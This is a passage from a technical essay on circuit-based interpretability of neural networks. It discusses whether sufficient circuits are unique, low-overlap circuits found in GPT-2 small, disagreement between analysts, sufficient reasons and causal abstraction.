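They answer their own criticism by suggesting that models may reuse general operations, such as looking up a word in the prompt, and that this may help them handle new situations. A shared circuit would then be a real part of how the model performs each task. That is plausible, but a shared component could also be one that every computation needs, as every program on a computer needs the power supply. Removing the component does not show which kind it is.

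### When sufficiency is enough

Whether a circuit needs to be more than sufficient depends on its purpose. It does not have to be necessary, complete or specific to one task if the purpose is to prune a network or to give a short description of a part that works, which are two of the uses that Adolfi and colleagues name.

Someone who wants a smaller model for a single task, for example, can ignore any backup pathways in the original. Anani and colleagues judge their circuits partly by accuracy and size. On three language tasks, their certified circuits matched the best accuracy of EAP-IG circuits while using 38% to 75% fewer edges. A redundant pathway outside the circuit would not undermine that result.

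Other purposes require more. Disabling a behaviour takes a blocking set, and predicting how a model will respond to damage takes a complete circuit.

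## What if several different circuits suffice?

In the two-path example, the circuits {A} and {B} are equally small and both match the model, so a researcher who asks which neuron produces the output gets two answers and no reason to prefer either. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if data free of sampling error would determine it uniquely. Similarly, a circuit explanation is identifiable if the stated criteria and the available tests single it out.

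*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an interpretability task by three choices: the questions to ask about the model and how much weight each gets, the explanations to consider, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one of those explanations has the lowest average error.

An appendix works through a network equivalent to the two-path example. Let p be the probability that x = 1, and suppose we only want to explain what the model outputs for each x. Under zero ablation, {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have an average error of 0, and the empty circuit has an average error of p. More data cannot break the tie, because all three circuits match the model's output exactly.

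Requiring a minimal circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves both {A} and {B}. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule based on the network's structure or behaviour must score the two circuits equally. A rule could choose between them by label, but that choice would carry no information about the network.

### Richer interventions

The appendix breaks the tie by adding questions about what the model outputs when someone sets neuron A or B to 0 or 1. If a circuit contains the neuron, the intervention changes the neuron's value. Otherwise, the intervention has no effect on the circuit. The table gives the outputs, where x means the output equals the input.

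| Intervention | Model | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 0 | x | 0 | x | x |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | x | 1 |
| B set to 0 | x | x | 0 | x |
| B set to 1 | 1 | x | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the model in every row, so the task is now identifiable. The answer is the pair that minimality excluded, which here is the whole model. Wang and colleagues' completeness condition selects the same pair.

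The same thing happens beyond this example. Adding questions can only eliminate candidates, and the whole model always remains because it answers every question correctly. Intervening on a component that a circuit omits can't change the circuit's output, so under an exact test the circuit must include every component that can change the model's output. In a language model, almost every component changes the token scores slightly, so the unique answer would be close to the whole model. Allowing a tolerance keeps the circuit small but may let several circuits pass again.

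Single-component interventions can also fail to distinguish between sufficient circuits. Suppose four hidden neurons A, B, C and D each compute ReLU(x), and the output is 1 if their sum is at least 2. Setting one neuron to 0 or 1 never changes the model's output. It never changes the output of a circuit with three of the four neurons either, so all four such circuits pass the test, as does the whole model. Telling them apart requires intervening on pairs of neurons. With x = 0, for example, setting C and D to 1 changes the model's output to 1, but the output of {A, B, C} stays at 0.

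GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Intervening on any pair or triple also requires choosing values and prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding suitable interventions in larger networks as an open problem, partly because some redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts.

### Every circuit in a small network

The two-path example is built by hand, and training might not produce such ties. To find out, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check exhaustively. One, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR. They ran each of its possible circuits with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 that made no errors on the validation data.

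That number overstates how many minimal circuits there are, because it includes circuits that contain other sufficient circuits. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the sparsest circuit left more than one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

They repeated the search on networks with two to five neurons per hidden layer, trained on various logic gates. To keep the number of circuits manageable, they tested only those that left out more than 30% of the components, so their counts are lower bounds. They counted the ways to read these circuits as logic gates, and one circuit can have many readings. The median count rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one reading. The count fell as a network learned more gates at once, up to four,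 which suggests that spare capacity is one reason the counts are so high.

A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had layers of 784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. Its last four layers contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Méloux and colleagues say that these extend to the full network only if the earlier layers also contain a valid circuit. Keeping the earlier layers whole meets this condition, so the full network has at least 3,209 sufficient circuits, though nobody has tried to remove most of the neurons in them.

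### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

Exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, but researchers can look for a second circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* optimises a mask over the edges, with a penalty for every edge that an earlier circuit used. For name completion in GPT-2 small, it found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt under zero ablation. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either circuit. The paper describes this as close to chance, though two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On several grammar tasks and one coding task, pairs of circuits with 91% to 100% accuracy overlapped by 5% to 11%.

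Twenty searches for name-completion circuits used 7,382 edges between them, and only 11 edges appeared in all twenty circuits. The authors conclude that the searches do not converge on a common core, but with only those 11 edges running, the model still chose the right name more than 90% of the time. Three of the 11 form a route from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output, and this route alone scored 86.7%.

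The shared edges may also explain why removing the first of the two large circuits from the model reduced accuracy to 46%, even though the remaining network still contained all but 96 edges of the second circuit. Unlike neuron B, which still works after A is removed, the second circuit no longer worked once the shared edges were gone and thousands of edges outside the circuit were back. The loss of the shared edges is probably the main reason, since removing just the three-edge route from the full model cut accuracy from 100% to 31%. The search also favoured such edges because it rewarded circuits whose removal broke the task.

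Removing any one of the route's three edges from the full model left at least 99.8% accuracy, so no single edge is indispensable. When the researchers barred all three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though it did find accurate circuits for each of the two name orders separately. Fewer circuits work for both orders than for a single order, so a wider input domain leaves fewer alternatives.

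Circuits also overlap more when the search uses a stricter measure. With Edge Pruning, the mask method described earlier, the least similar pair of name-completion circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the search rewarded only the right name, and by 34% when it had to match the model's full output distribution. In both large circuits, components overlap much more than edges, so the differences are mostly in how information travels between the same heads and blocks.

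### The existence theorem

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also contains a theorem that low-overlap circuits exist. It depends on four assumptions:

- Each edge adds a term to the residual stream, and pruning deletes that term. The model has no layer normalisation, a rescaling step in real transformers.
- The effects of the edges on the logits add up, apart from a small error.
- On every prompt, the model's top answer leads the next one by at least γ, and pruning changes no logit by more than δ, where δ is less than γ/2.
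- Two sets of edges with little overlap have total effects on the logits that differ by at most δ.

Both sets therefore give the model's top answer on every prompt, because pruning can lower the leading logit by at most δ and raise a rival by at most δ, which is not enough to close a gap of γ. But the third assumption already guarantees this agreement for any circuit it covers, and the fourth supplies the low-overlap pair. The theorem thus assumes, rather than proves, that the circuits stay close to the model.

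A counting argument in the proof is meant to justify the fourth assumption. It divides the range of possible total effects into cells of width δ. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so their effects differ by at most δ. A second counting argument shows when a cell containing many circuits must include two with little overlap.

This argument covers very few prompts. Each logit on each prompt adds a dimension, which at least doubles the paper's bound on the number of cells. The proof counts the output of each head or MLP block as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. The proof can therefore guarantee that two circuits share a cell only if there are fewer than 156 logits in total, or at most 77 prompts with two relevant names each. Two circuits in the same cell are close to each other but not necessarily to the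 model. The theorem adds little to the evidence from the searches that language models have low-overlap circuits.

### Separate sets that change an answer

In a second, smaller-scale study, Yavuz tested alternatives exhaustively. Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B answered two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" This made Qwen and Llama each prefer the intermediate answer on 10 of 11 questions, and Gemma on 8 of 10. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

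Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons and found that the full group was rarely needed to change a model's preferred answer. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Some questions had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the answer. This was true of 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, counting only questions on which the full group changed the answer.

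These subsets change an answer rather than reproduce one, so they are not sufficient circuits, and their existence doesn't imply that several sufficient circuits exist. In the earlier chain of E and L, patching either neuron can change the output, which gives two disjoint subsets, but the only sufficient circuit contains both neurons.

Disjoint subsets were also more common when the model was unsure. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the right answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the results. A narrow lead should be easy to overturn in several ways, so disjoint subsets in these cases are better evidence of a narrow lead than of redundancy. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from the logits and did not check what text the models would generate.

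### Different analysts, different circuits

If several circuits suffice, two competent researchers may report different ones. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens, to see whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. The study used name completion in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation.

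Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule. The median overlap between two circuits was 4% of their edges. A fixed rule then converted each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the circuits, was that the behaviour occurs in the early layers and involves many components. The next, produced by 28%, was that it occurs in the late layers and involves few components. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. Holding the metric constant, the most influential choice, reduced this only to 59%.

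Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The selected circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and 18% of all pairs consist of one of the smallest and one of the largest. Such a pair can overlap by at most 0.1%, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The choice of analysis affects where researchers locate the behaviour, but the effect is smaller than one would conclude from the headline figure.

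### Many circuits, one computation

Different circuits can give the same explanation. In the two-path example, A and B both copy the input, so {A} and {B} carry out the same computation in different places. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that this is also true of their 75 token-copying circuits. They searched for a circuit three times in each of five models under each of five conditions. Four conditions used words from different frequency bands in the training data, and the fifth sampled words in proportion to their frequency.

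Circuits for the same condition overlapped by 38.5% to 79.5% on average, depending on the model, and circuits for different conditions overlapped slightly less. To test whether the models handle rare and common words differently, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one condition. If the added edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly with the words for which the search had selected them, but they improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Circuits from repeated searches also worked about equally well on each other's test data, even in the largest model, where only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches.

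To check that their methods could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorised one, depending on a cue. Direct ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these models, and the circuit analysis detected the difference in all six.

Mahale argues that this reading does not fit the GPT-2 circuits. If they all performed the same computation, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. But two circuits were both right or both wrong on only 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance given each circuit's accuracy and 1 is perfect agreement.

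But many of these circuits are not sufficient. A third of them have ten edges, and the smallest circuits chose the right one of two names only 51% of the time, which is about chance. Only 877 of the 7,561 circuits came from the metric for sufficiency. More than half came from comprehensiveness, a metric based on the damage done by removing a circuit. The larger circuits are a better test, because disagreement between circuits that fail at the task doesn't show whether sufficient circuits disagree. Accuracy rose with size to 95%, but kappa never exceeded 0.047, so even accurate circuits seem to make largely unrelated mistakes.

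Bayat Makou and colleagues' figures do not rule this out for token copying. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, about as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. The circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples at 88% accuracy, and on 92% at 96% accuracy. The stronger evidence for a single computation is that the edges help equally across conditions. This supports the claim that these models copy rare and common words in the same way, but the circuits could still differ in their errors.

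### Options for an interpreter

One response is to report every circuit that passes. In the two-path example, this means reporting that either neuron suffices. In a large model nobody can list all the circuits, and even counting them is hard, so researchers have to sample them by repeating the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the edges that most searches select. This works when the circuits share a core, but it can fail when they don't. If half the searches on the two-path example returned {A} and half returned {B}, neither neuron would have a majority, and the combined circuit would be empty. Mahale proposes reporting what share of the defensible analyses support a claim, and accepting the claim only if that share is high enough. The most common claim about name completion had the support of 41% of the analyses, below the 80% that the most lenient version of this rule requires.

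A researcher who needs a single circuit can strengthen the test with a wider input domain, a stricter measure or more interventions. A stronger test usually leads to a larger circuit and requires more computation.

The remaining option is to group circuits by function, so that {A} and {B} count as one explanation, that a neuron copies the input. Méloux and colleagues note that, on a pragmatic view, several explanations are acceptable as long as each is useful for prediction or control. Grouping circuits by function still requires a standard for when two functions are the same. In the earlier XOR network, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} both output x₂ for every input, but the first copies x₂ while the second computes x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂). They count as the same explanation only if the standard ignores intermediate steps.

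## What does a sufficient circuit explain?

In the two-path example, someone who knows only the circuit {A} can predict the model's output for both inputs and ignore the other hidden neuron. The best argument for calling a sufficient circuit an explanation is that it is smaller than the model but gives the same output. Adolfi and colleagues take this pragmatic view and want interpretability methods to return short descriptions that people can use to answer questions about a model and to intervene on it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model used to answer a chosen set of questions about the original.

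On this view, how much a circuit explains depends on which questions we can answer with it. A list of the model's inputs and outputs would also predict those outputs, but only for the inputs listed, and it would contain nothing from inside the model. A circuit can run on new inputs, although its outputs aren't guaranteed to match the model's outside its input domain.

### What each kind of circuit is good for

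Adolfi and colleagues list the uses of each kind of circuit. The examples in the table use the two-path model under zero ablation, with x = 1 unless stated otherwise.

| Kind of circuit | Use in description | Use in prediction or control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | neurons that produce the behaviour alone; the smallest such circuit is the shortest description | run the circuit without the model; if it is minimal, ablating any neuron breaks it | {A} or {B} |
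| Quasi-minimal | the same, with one known breaking point | ablating the breaking point breaks the circuit | {A}, with A as the breaking point |
| Necessary | key steps that all sufficient circuits rely on | ablating these neurons breaks every sufficient circuit | {A, B} |
| Blocking set | neurons the model needs in its current state | ablating them changes the model's output | {A, B} |
| Robustness | how much redundancy supports the behaviour | ablating few enough neurons changes nothing | any one neuron can go |
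| Patched | neurons that drive the behaviour in a given context | patching them steers or edits the model | {A}, patched from x = 1 into x = 0 |

The predictions in the first two rows are only about the circuit. In the model, B can substitute for A, so controlling the model requires one of the other kinds.

### Sufficient reasons

A similar notion for a model's inputs is the *sufficient reason*, a set of input features whose values fix the model's decision whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hypothetical journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, whatever else it contains. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) gives "abductive explanation" as another name. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche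 and Hirth, 2020) also requires that the set stop being sufficient if any feature is removed.

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) has an example with three yes-or-no features, here called p, q and r. Its formula outputs p if r is 1 and q if r is 0. For the input p = 1, q = 1, r = 0, the output is 1.

| Features held | Features that vary | Output | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| q and r | p | always 1 | yes |
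| p and q | r | always 1 | yes |
| p and r | q | 0 when q = 0 | no |
| q | p and r | 0 when p = 0 and r = 1 | no |

The decision has two minimal sufficient reasons, {q, r} and {p, q}. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) also defines necessary reasons, which here are {q} and {p, r}. Each necessary reason shares a feature with every sufficient reason, just as a necessary set of components shares a member with every sufficient circuit.

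The full list of reasons for a decision can reveal bias that the decision itself does not show. Suppose p is a protected feature, such as an applicant's sex. This decision did not depend on p, because p appears in one reason but not in the other. But *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* explains that when a protected feature appears in some reasons but not all, the classifier must be biased on some other input. In the example, the output equals p whenever r is 1.

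Both notions keep one part and let the rest vary. A sufficient reason fixes the values of some features for one decision, whereas a circuit's components go on computing and take different values for different inputs. A sufficient reason also depends only on the model's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs have the same sufficient reasons, though their sufficient circuits can differ. For example, {p, q} is a sufficient reason even though a program that followed the rule would check that r is 0 and never read p.

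A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of values of the features outside it, whereas a circuit is usually tested with the components outside it fixed at one chosen set of values, such as zeros. Sufficient reasons are therefore monotone, meaning that adding a feature can't make a sufficient set insufficient, because it only leaves fewer combinations to check. Adding a component to a circuit can make it insufficient, as in the XOR network.

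For sufficient reasons, greedy removal therefore always ends with a minimal reason, but each check is computationally hard. Barceló and colleagues prove that for multi-layer perceptrons, checking a proposed reason is coNP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to verify but may be hard to find. Deciding whether a small enough reason exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Checking a circuit on a single input takes one run, and the search for a small circuit is only NP-complete.

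### Where and what

A circuit shows where a computation happens, and because it comes with its weights, it also specifies its function exactly. But the whole model specifies its function exactly too. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, but lack an account in terms that people understand. Sun and Toneva allow a circuit to count as an interpretation of itself, but call this interpretation trivial and not very useful.

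Deriving an algorithm from a circuit requires assigning a meaning to each component, and often several assignments fit. Méloux and colleagues interpret the neurons of small XOR networks as logic gates by choosing a cut-off for each neuron, above which its activation counts as 1. In the network with 85 perfect circuits, they found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit. For one circuit in another XOR network, they list all 24 interpretations.

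The list shows that the ambiguity comes from the choice of cut-off. One first-layer neuron is a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1) if the cut-off is −0.003, and a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0) if the cut-off is 0.321. Both readings work because the neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when one is on, and highest when neither is. In half of the 24 readings, this neuron is the NAND gate and its neighbour is the NOR gate. In the other half, they swap.

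Counting 24 readings overstates the disagreement, because they use only six sets of cut-offs, with four readings for each set. Readings with the same cut-offs give every neuron the same value on every input. Their gates differ only for combinations of values that no input produces, such as one neuron indicating that both inputs are on while its neighbour indicates that neither is. The NAND–NOR ambiguity also depends on the rule that every variable has two values. A variable with three values, for the number of inputs that are on, would describe the neuron without forcing a choice between NAND and NOR.

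### Matching a circuit to an algorithm

Interventions can create the impossible combinations needed to distinguish readings that agree on every ordinary input. Geiger and colleagues' theory of *causal abstraction* uses interventions to test whether an algorithm describes a network's internal steps as well as its outputs. An *alignment* gives each variable of the algorithm a separate group of neurons and a rule that translates their activations into the variable's value. It can leave some neurons out. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if translating the result of an intervention on the network always gives the same answer as making the translated intervention in the algorithm.

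Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. If the base input is two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". In a source input whose first pair is a square and a pentagon, that pair doesn't match. Copying this result into the run on the base input changes the algorithm's answer to "true", because neither pair now counts as matching. If some group of neurons encodes whether the first pair matches, copying their activations from the source run should change the network's answer in the same way.

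This is called an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, it is just how often their outputs agree without a swap.

In the two-path example, consider an algorithm with one intermediate variable V, which copies x and becomes the output. If V corresponds to neuron A alone, the algorithm and the network agree on three of the four swaps, an accuracy of 75%. They disagree when the base has x = 1 and the source has x = 0, because the algorithm outputs 0 but B keeps the network's output at 1. If V corresponds to A and B together, they agree on all four swaps. So "copy the input" correctly describes the circuit {A} run alone, but A by itself does not play that role in the full model.

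This test is stricter than sufficiency only if the translation rules are simple. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily complex translations can map any neural network to any algorithm. In effect, the translation can then do the computation that the network is supposed to do. Most studies allow only linear translations because they hypothesize that models encode features linearly. Without that restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to accept for a better match.

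Even with simple translations, several algorithms can fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on the network with the 24 readings, and four aligned perfectly, though these four are more alike than they look. The first is "not both inputs, and at least one", and the second is "not (both or neither)", which is the same calculation with each intermediate value reversed. The other two add a redundant check that at least one input is on. The location of the calculation within the network was more ambiguous, since either of two neurons could represent "at least one".

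### Comparing readings without writing them down

Sun and Toneva test whether two models share an algorithm without identifying the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They check whether a variant's activations are more similar to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, each outcome should be equally likely, and the score, called *congruity*, is close to 1. If variants of the same model are always more similar to each other, the score is 0.

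The first test used six hand-written algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four algorithms sort the list and two count, and each had 100 implementations. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the name-completion task, it averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 model family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

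Such a result could let researchers interpret a small model and apply the interpretation to a large one. They would still have to interpret the small model, and the result depends on the circuits being correct. If a circuit omits an important component, altering that component changes the computation the variants are supposed to share. Models in one family may also have similar activations for other reasons, such as similar training.

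### Size and understanding

Researchers usually prefer smaller circuits because they expect them to be easier to understand. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies suggesting that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts. The name-completion circuit has 26 heads, which exceeds that limit. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) mentions the general criticism that sufficient reasons, too, may become too large to comprehend when a model has many variables.

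The number of parts in a circuit is a weak guide to how hard it is to understand. Thirty neurons that all copy the input can be explained in one sentence, but a circuit of only three may have no simple explanation if the weights are unrelated and each neuron has several meanings. The smallest circuit has the shortest description only if every neuron takes equally long to describe.

The best argument for judging a circuit by its size is that size is easy to measure and a circuit with thousands of unexplained parts is certainly too large to follow. But reducing the number of parts is not enough to make a circuit intelligible. Wang and colleagues made their 26 heads intelligible by grouping those with the same function into classes, such as name movers. Causal abstraction includes the same step, since it merges many neurons into one variable.

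### Networks with random weights

In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because of a statistical error, parts of its brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study because many interpretability methods also return plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

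The paper proposes running the same method on B randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies, probably because the word encodings that enter the network already contain much of that information.

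These experiments did not involve circuits, and applying the same control to circuits needs some care. Méloux and colleagues found several readings even in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These aren't false discoveries in the same sense, because the networks do compute the gate and a circuit in them can reproduce it. A random network may also give nearly the same output for every input, in which case even the empty circuit matches it. Scoring each circuit only by how well it matches its own network could therefore make random networks look easier to explain than trained ones. It would be fairer to fix the behaviour and the circuit size, then compare how well the best circuit in each network performs the task.

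Researchers need such a control when they present the circuit as something the model learned. They can show that the circuit is sufficient without one, because sufficiency is a fact about one network that they can check directly.
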